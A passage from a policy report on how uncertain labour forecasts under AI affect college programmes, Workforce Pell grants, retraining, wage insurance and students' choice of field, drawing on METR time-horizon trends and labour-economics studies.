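1. They took scores from five outside studies. Three of these rate what AI could do in theory. Felten, Raj and Seamans asked survey respondents whether ten uses of AI related to the abilities that jobs require. Eloundou and colleagues used experts and the AI model GPT-4 to judge whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. Eisfeldt and colleagues applied a similar test using an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other two studies are based on how people actually use AI, one on records from Anthropic's Claude and the other on records from Microsoft's Copilot.
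2. They converted each score into a percentile rank, the share of occupations with a lower score in the same study. Some studies left out some occupations, so BLS estimated 211 of the 4,155 ranks from the other studies and the occupation's broad group.
3. For each occupation, they took the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two ranks based on use.
4. They used a clustering algorithm, which puts occupations with similar pairs of medians together, to form the four groups.

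Suppose an occupation ranks 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60 in the theoretical studies, and 0.70 and 0.40 in the studies of use. Its medians are 0.80 and 0.55, so the algorithm would group it with other occupations where AI could do much of the work but people use it only moderately.

Percentile ranks let BLS combine studies that use different scales, but they discard information about how capable AI is. If AI became able to do twice as much of every job, each occupation would keep the same rank and group. An occupation in the low group is less exposed than others, but BLS warns readers not to treat it as safe.

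The theoretical scores are also old, describing AI as it was no later than mid-2023, and most of the five studies cover only language models, not image or video tools. The usage data are newer, from 2024 and 2025, but may mostly reflect early adopters of two products. A student who consults the categories in 2026 and graduates in 2030 will be relying partly on judgements about AI as it was seven years earlier.

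The categories also don't separate jobs that AI takes over from jobs where it helps, a difference that mattered for young workers in the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The five studies treat a job as a set of separate tasks, so they don't account for bottlenecks such as the rule that a doctor must make the final reading of a scan.

BLS says the categories do not forecast employment, so they do not protect against a wrong forecast of demand. They are more useful against the third kind of error, teaching the wrong things. A college can use them to find courses that prepare students for tasks AI may already do, but it still has to work out what to teach instead.

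### How far AI could move during a degree

The most widely cited measure of AI's pace is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours.

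The table compares that rate with some of the training times in earlier sections. It assumes that the rate stays constant.

| Period | Months | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| A 15-week course | 3.5 | 1 |
| UNC Charlotte's AI degree, from the last job adverts it counted to its planned start | 19 | 5 |
| A four-year degree | 48 | 13 |
| Medical school and a five-year radiology residency | 108 | 30 |

Thirteen doublings would multiply the time horizon by roughly 10,000, from 27 hours to about 280,000 hours, or 140 years of full-time work for one person. This is not a sensible prediction about any actual job.

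Small errors in the doubling time lead to very large errors in a four-year forecast. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, changed how the analysis treats uncertainty about human completion times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The estimate is therefore quite robust, but if the doubling time is 10% longer than 3.6 months, the time horizon grows about 4,500-fold over four years, and if it is 10% shorter, about 29,000-fold.

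Equal multiples of an AI system's time horizon may not be equal amounts of progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR (2026) also cautions against speculating about horizons of months or years. Its tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects that take months require people to work together.

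Much professional work is harder to check than code. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. However, the newest models came close to the required standard, which models a year earlier had clearly missed. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

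Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI performance inside companies is far below the trend. At an 80% success rate, he finds that estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times the figure from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times the figure from Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's rate. If the gap stayed constant, office work would lag the benchmarks by less than half the length of a college degree. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would make the lag longer.

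As in radiology, the number of jobs also depends on how demand responds. If AI doubles the amount of software each developer can write, the number of developers stays the same when customers want twice as much software and falls by a quarter when they want only 50% more. METR doesn't measure customer demand or how quickly companies adopt the tools.

Informed people also disagree about when AI could replace experts. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation, and put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at about 20%. The full range of opinion is probably wider. If Patel is right, students who entered college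 in 2026 will graduate just as AI catches up with the best people in their field, whereas Erdil's median date would give them about ten years of work before full automation.

### AI majors, minors and required courses

Colleges have responded to AI mostly by adding courses with AI in the title. TechSpot reports that the University of California, San Diego, opened the state's first undergraduate major in AI. About one in five applications to its computer science department over two years were for the new major. The number of computer science majors across the University of California fell 6% in 2025, to 12,652, and San Diego was the only campus without a decline.

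San Diego limited its first classes to protect quality and plans to expand later. Starting small also limits the harm if demand for graduates proves weak. But applications measure what students want, and if the department expands because of them, it will repeat the second kind of error by graduating large classes after employers' interest has peaked. Departments did this in the dot-com boom and again in the early 2020s.

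A new major protects students against outdated skills only if its content is substantially different. UNC Charlotte's AI degree can share most of its coursework with computer science, so its graduates will probably suffer too if employers want fewer developers. But the overlap also means they will lose little if employers stop caring about the AI label.

A minor is a smaller commitment than a major, usually taking 15 to 18 of the 120 credits in an American degree, so a student who chooses the wrong one still has most of their credits in other subjects. Virginia Commonwealth University offers an AI minor for students outside computer science, according to the Associated Press' *The computer science major is dying* (2026). Faith Maeba, a psychology student there, is taking it because she is considering graduate study of how people behave at work. Northwestern University's music school offers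 a certificate in music and AI.

Some universities now require every student to learn about AI. Purdue University has made it a graduation requirement, and Ohio State University's AI fluency requirement includes workshops. Harvard University covers the subject in its first-year writing classes, where students learn how language models work and discuss copyright and disinformation. Peter Stone, who chairs computer science at the University of Texas at Austin, compares AI literacy with basic mathematics, reading and writing.

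These requirements largely avoid the first two kinds of error, because a university doesn't have to guess how many AI specialists employers will hire. The main risk is the third kind, since a workshop on a particular tool could be out of date before the student graduates, as happened to much of the advice on writing prompts in 2023. Lessons on how models work, or on how to check their answers, should last longer.

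Maeba says her minor is "giving me an edge". That advantage will shrink if most universities require similar courses, because more applicants will then have the same skill. A graduate without it might be worse off, but requiring it of everyone can't raise everyone's chances of getting a particular job. The requirements are too new for anyone to know how they affect graduates' pay or employment.

### Federal grants for short courses

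Congress has extended Pell Grants, federal aid that low-income students don't normally have to repay, to shorter courses. For decades, students could use the grants only for courses of at least 15 weeks and 600 hours (Hollingsworth, 2026, *As Pell grants expand, students see openings to afford short-term job training*). Since July 2026, a new version called Workforce Pell has also covered courses of 8 to just under 15 weeks.

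The Department of Education's *Accountability in Higher Education and Access through Demand-driven Workforce Pell* (2026) sets the rules for Workforce Pell. A state's governor must first confirm that a course prepares students for high-skill, high-wage or in-demand work and meets employers' hiring requirements. Students must also be able to count the course towards a longer qualification. The department then checks the course's results.

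| Test | Until 2028–29 | From 2029–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | 70% finish within one and a half times the normal length | The same |
| Placement | 70% have any job in the second quarter after leaving | 70% have a job in the occupation they trained for, or a comparable one |
| Price | The governor considers the cost and expected wages | Fees can't exceed "value-added earnings", once the department can calculate them |

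The temporary placement test counts a trained welder who works as a cashier as placed, the same weakness that many bootcamps exploited. The Department of Education's *Trump Administration Implements Workforce Pell Grant Provisions* (2026) applies the placement rate only to people who finish the course. A course could therefore qualify if 70% of its students finish and 70% of those find any job, which is only 49% of the people who start. A stricter test comes later, and the department can give a state an extra year to prepare for it.

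Value-added earnings are the median earnings of working graduates who received the grant, adjusted for local prices, minus 150% of the poverty line for a single person. If the poverty line were $16,000, the department would subtract $24,000. A course whose graduates had median earnings of $30,000 could then charge up to $6,000, and one whose graduates had median earnings of $24,000 or less would lose its funding. Despite the name, the calculation doesn't compare graduates with similar people who didn't take the course, or with their own earlier pay. If graduates' median earnings were $30,000 both before and after training, the course would still be credited with $6,000 of added value.

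The results also arrive late. Under the department's definitions, the first students it can include are those who finished in 2026–27, and it will use their 2028 earnings to set the price limit for 2030–31. The limit may not apply to small courses, because the department does not calculate a figure if fewer than 30 grant recipients finished over four years.

Short courses protect students well against a wrong forecast. A student who finishes in 15 weeks needs the state to be right about employer demand for months, not years. The rule's definition of an in-demand occupation protects students less. An occupation can qualify if it has, or is officially projected to have, enough positions to matter to the local economy. States must review their lists at least every two years, but errors in the BLS projections can still end up in them.

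The definition also counts jobs but not the people training for them, so a governor could approve pharmacy technician courses at several colleges for the same vacancies. If too few graduates found jobs, the courses would eventually fail the placement test, and the colleges couldn't use this funding for similar courses for two years. That would protect later students, but it would come too late for the graduates who couldn't find work.

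Employers must have a say in whether a course teaches the right skills, which is a reasonable defence against the third kind of error. A course must also have met the rules for 12 months before a college applies. The wait keeps federal money away from sudden fashions like prompt engineering, but it also delays useful new AI courses.

So far, Workforce Pell grants have gone mostly to training for established occupations. The department first approved an emergency medical technician course in Iowa and a medical assistant course in Indiana. By October, five Texas colleges could offer the grants for subjects including welding, machining and drawing blood (Dey, 2026, *Texas students can use Workforce Pell for job training*). Much of this work is physical and in person, so language models are less likely to replace it soon.

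Only 12 states had set out how colleges could apply by the day before Workforce Pell opened (Nadworny, 2026, *'Workforce Pell' kicks off, but colleges find that few programs qualify*). The Presidents Forum cites a federal estimate of 187,000 recipients a year up to 2035. The final rule, however, bases its paperwork costs on about 100 courses, which would mean an average of 1,870 recipients in each. The recipient estimate therefore seems to depend on many more courses joining later.

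Students still bear some of the cost. The policy group New America estimates that the maximum grant is $1,260 for an eight-week course and $4,310 for one of just under 15 weeks, according to Education Week (2026). Sydney Webb, a bartender in North Carolina whom Hollingsworth interviewed, halved her working hours for an eight-week nursing assistant course. Someone who gave up 20 hours a week at $15 an hour would lose $2,400 over eight weeks, almost twice the maximum grant for a course of that length.

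### Australia's shortage list

Jobs and Skills Australia, a national agency that the Australian government set up in 2022, publishes a yearly Occupation Shortage List that governments use when deciding which training to subsidise. The agency asks employers who have recently advertised what share of their vacancies they filled, and treats a share below about two-thirds as a sign of shortage. Its 2024 list put 303 of 916 occupations, or 33%, in national shortage.

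This is closer to the employers' meaning of "shortage" than the economist's, but the agency also looks at why posts stay empty. In some occupations too few qualified people apply, and the agency separates those that need long training from those that need only a short course. In others, enough qualified people apply but employers consider them unsuitable, or workers soon leave. More college places would help where too few qualified people apply, but would do little in the other cases. American reports of shortages have often missed that distinction, so the Australian approach gives some protection against overestimating how many people to train.

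Vacancy surveys do less to address the training lag. A survey of this year's vacancies can justify a short course starting next year, but it is a poor reason to begin a four-year degree.

AI makes this weakness worse. *Our Gen AI Transition*, the agency's 2025 study, concluded that generative AI was more likely to assist workers than replace them, and the yearly list will help show whether that holds. But the list is based on vacancies, so a fall in demand will appear only after employers have cut hiring, and by then several classes of students will have enrolled.

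## What reduces the cost of a wrong forecast

Given forecasters' record since the 1950s, students who will graduate in 2030 have little reason to trust today's projections. Colleges and governments can still limit the harm from a wrong forecast. They can teach skills useful in many occupations, retrain people who lose their jobs, move some of the financial risk away from students, or let students and colleges commit to less at a time. Most of the evidence on these policies comes from years when trade or technology hurt some occupations while others kept hiring. AI may hurt many occupations at once, which would leave people with fewer occupations to move into.

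### General and specific skills

A student with general skills can move to another occupation if the forecast for the first one was wrong. Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues (2015), in *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Life-Cycle*, tested whether this pays off over a career. They compared men with general and vocational education at different ages, using a survey of 18 countries from 1994 to 1998. Their basic equation has this form:

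chance of having a job = usual age pattern + β1 × general + β2 × general × (age − 16) + controls

"General" is 1 for men with a general education and 0 for men with a vocational one. In the 11 countries with large vocational systems, β1 was −6.9 percentage points and β2 was 0.21 points a year. Men with a general education were therefore less likely to have a job at first, but caught up after 6.9 / 0.21 ≈ 33 years, at about age 49. Adjusting for literacy scores raised the crossover age to 54.

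The pattern was strongest in Denmark, Germany and Switzerland, where many students train as apprentices. It did not appear in countries with little vocational schooling, including the United States, so an American student can't use it to choose between statistics and data science.

Physical wear or early retirement could produce the same pattern. But in German data from 2006, the pattern also held within occupations and in jobs that don't involve heavy lifting. After Austrian plants closed, younger blue-collar workers were more likely than white-collar workers to be employed, but those over 50 were less likely. The method still assumes that the younger men in a survey will fare in thirty years as the older men do now.

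The main objection to general education is that specific skills get people into a first job. Over a whole career, the estimates for the 11 countries favour vocational education. Its early advantage adds up to about 1.1 extra years in work before age 49, and general education's later advantage offsets only about 0.3 of a year by 65. In the German data, excluding jobs done mostly standing, the two totals are closer, at about 1.8 and 1.3 years. These totals ignore pay and depend on the starting gap in employment, which is the less reliable estimate because different kinds of student choose each type of education.

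In the United States, the extra pay from applied degrees in science, technology, engineering and mathematics also fell by more than half in the first ten years of work, according to Deming and Noray's *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work* (2018). If such a degree adds 30% to pay at first, it adds less than 15% after a decade.

Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, explain this by noting that workers learn on the job while some of their existing skills become obsolete. They used job adverts from 2007 to 2019 to measure how quickly each occupation's skill requirements changed. Suppose workers gain 5% in skill each year, but lose 4% in a fast-changing occupation and 1% in a slow-changing one. After ten years, their skills have grown by about 10% in the fast-changing occupation and 48% in the slow-changing one. Graduates in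 technical subjects tended to move to slower-changing occupations as they gained experience. Technical degrees are still worthwhile, because half of a large pay advantage remains, but a starting salary is a poor guide to pay at 35.

AI could make general skills less valuable too. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) found that the occupations most exposed to language models involve many cognitive tasks, both routine and non-routine. The literacy tests in the 1990s survey covered reading prose, using documents and working with numbers. Men who scored higher were more likely to be in work, and this advantage grew with age. Language models can now do much of the reading, document and number work these tests covered. If employers need fewer people for it, a general education could protect office workers less than it protected the men in the survey, while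 an electrician's specific skills might last longer.

General education may keep part of its old advantage. In the apprenticeship countries, men with a general education were more likely to receive further training as they got older, and the ability to learn a new job should still be useful. No study has yet followed workers long enough to show which effect is larger.

### Retraining after a job loss

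People who trained for the wrong occupation, or whose occupation later shrank, can retrain. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme that began in 1974, funds training and extended unemployment benefits for American workers who lose their jobs to imports or offshoring. Two major studies of the programme reached opposite conclusions.

*Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) compared participants with similar people who claimed unemployment insurance but did not join. It found little effect on whether participants were working or otherwise productively occupied. The Department of Labor's *The Benefits and Costs of the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* estimated a net loss for participants, for everyone else and for society as a whole, mainly because participants spent so long in the programme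 and out of work. It calculated that participants would come out ahead only if they earned at least $2,124 a year more than the comparison group from the fifth year after losing their jobs until retirement. The Heritage Foundation, a think tank that wants the programme to end, reports in *Trade Adjustment Assistance* that the evaluators estimated the loss to society at $53,802 per participant, and that only 37% of trainees found work in the occupation they had trained for.

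*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) found instead that the programme raised earnings by about $50,000 over ten years. Government investigators decide which layoffs qualify, and some approve more cases than others. Because the department assigns cases to them more or less at random, similar groups of workers can have different chances of approval only because different investigators read their files. Hyman used these differences to estimate the programme's effect, following about 300,000 workers.

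The studies differ partly in timing. Schochet and colleagues sampled people who lost their jobs shortly before the 2008 recession and followed them for four years. Many trainees finished in a very weak job market, while people who had not trained may have found work before it collapsed.

The studies also differ in whom they compared. Workers who choose retraining may have worse prospects than those who don't, in ways that matching can't detect. Hyman's data suggest this matters, since an ordinary comparison showed trained workers earning $964 a year less, while his method showed them earning more. His design is more convincing, but it mostly measures the effect on borderline cases, and he could not see which approved workers took the training.

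Even Hyman's gains faded, and by the tenth year trained workers earned no more per year than other workers. The gains lasted in states with longer training, which is some evidence against very short courses, although those states may differ in other ways. Hyman put average annual spending per person at about $6,200 on training and $13,200 on unemployment benefits. He estimated the return to society at 0% to 9.1% a year, depending on how much the taxes that fund this spending harm the economy.

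### Training linked to employers

A more successful kind of programme trains people for one industry with help from local employers. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed four randomised evaluations with 6,465 participants, mostly low-income adults without degrees. The programmes screened applicants, taught them skills for an industry such as health care or IT, and helped them find and keep jobs. In the year after training, participants earned 14% to 39% more than the control group. In the three evaluations that followed people for at least five years, participants still earned 12% to 34% more at the end of the follow-up.

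| Programme | Length | Net cost per person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per Scholas, IT | 15 weeks | $4,459 | $28,661 more earnings over five years |
| St. Nick's Alliance, environmental clean-up | 5 to 12 weeks | $7,527 | Little gain |
| Year Up, IT and business | One year | $23,135 | Earnings 34% higher in year five |
| Project Quest, health care | One to three years | About $10,500, without college costs | Earnings 15% higher in year eleven |

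Most of the lasting gain came from better-paid jobs, because the effect on employment faded. Katz and colleagues suggest that employers provide too little of this training because a rival can hire the worker afterwards. An outside organisation that pays for the training does not face that risk.

The trials compared people who had all passed the screening, so picking strong applicants does not explain the gains. But people who would have failed the screening may not see the same gains. St. Nick's also shows that copying the model does not guarantee gains.

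*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, by Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, uses records from the main federal job-training programme, covering about 108,000 periods of training, to compare trainees' earnings with those of similar people who received only help with their job search. Trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI, such as customer service representatives and office clerks, earned about $1,470 (14%) more a quarter than the comparison group. Those who aimed for another AI-intensive occupation gained only about $1,040. A revised version of the paper puts the gain for exposed workers at about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 in 2022–24, mainly because they moved to less exposed occupations.

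These estimates cover only the first three quarters after training, far too soon to see whether the gains fade, as Hyman found they did for Trade Adjustment Assistance. The first version included only people who had earnings in every quarter observed, but dropping that rule barely changed the results. Most of the gains also came in recent years, when employers were short of workers.

Retraining may not work as well if AI hits most occupations together, mainly because workers would have fewer better jobs to move to. In Hyman's study of trade, the gains came mostly from workers who moved to other areas, and trained workers in hard-hit areas were also more likely to change industry. Katz and colleagues cite a French experiment in which help with job search made other job seekers less likely to find work where unemployment was high, but not where it was low.

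Pay would probably fall in the occupations that people moved to. Suppose exposed occupations employ 40% of workers and the others employ 60%, and that each extra 1% of workers lowers pay by 0.4%, as in the engineering example. If a quarter of exposed workers retrained and moved, the other occupations would have 17% more workers, and pay there would fall by about 7%. That would cancel about half of the 14% gain, and people who already worked in those occupations would take the same pay cut. A trial that retrains a few hundred people is too small to detect this effect on pay.

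### Moving the risk away from students

Governments can also decide in advance who will pay if graduates earn less than expected. Suppose planners expected a graduate to earn $60,000 a year and to repay $3,000 a year on a student loan, but the graduate earns $48,000, which is 20% less. The table shows one year under five arrangements, before tax. The rules are simplified:

- Under income-linked repayment, graduates repay 10% of their income above $30,000.
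- Under an earnings test, a course loses public funding if its graduates' median pay is below $50,000.
- Wage insurance pays half of the gap between expected and actual pay, for two years.
- An employer that runs an apprenticeship pays for the training, so the apprentice has no loan.

| Arrangement | What the graduate keeps | Graduate's loss | Who else pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed loan repayments | $45,000 | $12,000 | Nobody |
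| Income-linked repayment | $46,200 | $10,800 | The lender receives $1,200 less |
| Earnings test, with a fixed loan | $45,000 | $12,000 | The college loses funding if the whole class does this badly |
| Wage insurance, with a fixed loan | $51,000 | $6,000 | The government pays $6,000 |
| Employer-paid apprenticeship | $48,000 | $12,000 | The employer may not recover its training costs |

Income-linked repayment covers only a tenth of the lost pay in this example. It keeps the loan affordable, which matters a lot to someone like Damia Sargent, who owes $96,000. But for most graduates, the lost earnings are the larger cost. UNC Charlotte expected its AI graduates' debt to be about a quarter of their first year's salary. If the government writes off the unpaid balance, students and colleges also have less reason to avoid courses that lead to low pay. Income-share agreements also tie payments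 to income, but BloomTech's contracts cancelled that protection after one missed payment.

An earnings test gives colleges a reason to care about graduates' pay, but it doesn't help the graduates whose low pay triggers it. It can also worsen the cobweb cycle, because a test based on past earnings closes courses when pay is low, and the smaller classes that result often graduate into a recovering market. The Workforce Pell price limit has this weakness because it uses earnings from two years before.

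In an apprenticeship, the employer forecasts which skills it will need and pays part of the cost if it is wrong. An employer usually knows its own needs better than a college does, and the apprentice already has a job while training. Hanushek and colleagues' results suggest a later drawback, because the early advantage of vocational education was largest in countries with many apprentices but also faded fastest there. Employers may also offer too few places because they fear losing trained staff to rivals.

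Of these policies, wage insurance has the best evidence, although it comes from older workers. People aged 50 or over in Trade Adjustment Assistance could receive up to half of the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years, without having to retrain. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) compared people just old enough to qualify with people slightly too young. According to their summary for Liberty Street Economics, *Wage Insurance* (2024), the offer raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years. It also raised earnings over four years by more than $18,000, or 26%, excluding the subsidy.

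The wage insurance scheme paid for itself through extra tax and lower unemployment benefits. Most of the gain came from people returning to work sooner, and there was no sign that they settled for worse jobs. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), a smaller study of Virginia, found that wage insurance and retraining may have similar long-run effects, which makes the cheaper policy look better.

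New graduates have no previous wage to insure. A wage insurance scheme for them would need an official estimate of what they should earn, which brings back the forecasting problem. If wage insurance covered many more workers, employers might also offer lower pay because the government would make up part of the difference.

All insurance relies on most people not claiming at the same time. If one occupation does badly, graduates in the others keep repaying their loans and paying tax. But if every graduate in the example earned 20% less, each would repay $1,800 instead of $3,000, so the lender's income would fall by 40%. Wage insurance would also cost more in those years, and it would no longer pay for itself if there were too few jobs for people to return to work quickly. A government could still cover those losses, since it can borrow more cheaply than a 22-year-old, but it should not expect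 the savings found in the trade programme.

### Shorter or reversible commitments

Students can also reduce the cost of a wrong forecast by choosing a field later. Suppose one of two fields will pay $70,000 when a student graduates and the other $50,000, but nobody can tell which is which when the student enters college. A student who chooses at random will earn $60,000 on average. If waiting two years lets the student pick the better-paid field 70% of the time, the average rises to 0.7 × 70,000 + 0.3 × 50,000 = $64,000.

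The $4,000 gain is smaller if choosing late adds a semester, which is likely in subjects like engineering, where courses build on each other. Popular departments may also be full by then. Crowding would shrink the gain further if many students switched at once.

Modular courses work in a similar way. If a degree consists of certificates that employers recognise, a student who leaves after a year still has a recognised qualification. It is difficult to make each part long enough to be useful. Gains faded in states with short retraining, but Per Scholas raised earnings for at least five years with a 15-week course. Its screening and contacts with employers may have mattered as much as the course's length.

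Colleges can add places that are easy to remove, by hiring temporary staff or renting rooms. They can also share courses between degrees, as UNC Charlotte does. Some of the programmes that Katz and colleagues reviewed go further:

- The Wisconsin Regional Training Partnership, an association of employers and unions in Milwaukee, develops courses of two to eight weeks to meet specific requests from employers.
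- Project Quest supports students through existing community college courses, so it has few classrooms of its own to fill.
- Per Scholas taught computer repair and refurbishing in the early 2000s and a wider range of IT skills a decade later. Its students' earnings rose by 35% in the first period and 26% in the second, in each case in the second year after they applied.

But using flexible capacity to meet one employer's training request can leave workers with skills that few other employers want, and Katz and colleagues warn that such training could increase that employer's power to hold down pay.

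Waiting to choose a field helps only if the fields turn out differently. If AI reduced pay in both of the student's fields to $50,000, two years of news would not help the student choose between them. A short course would still limit the student's loss.
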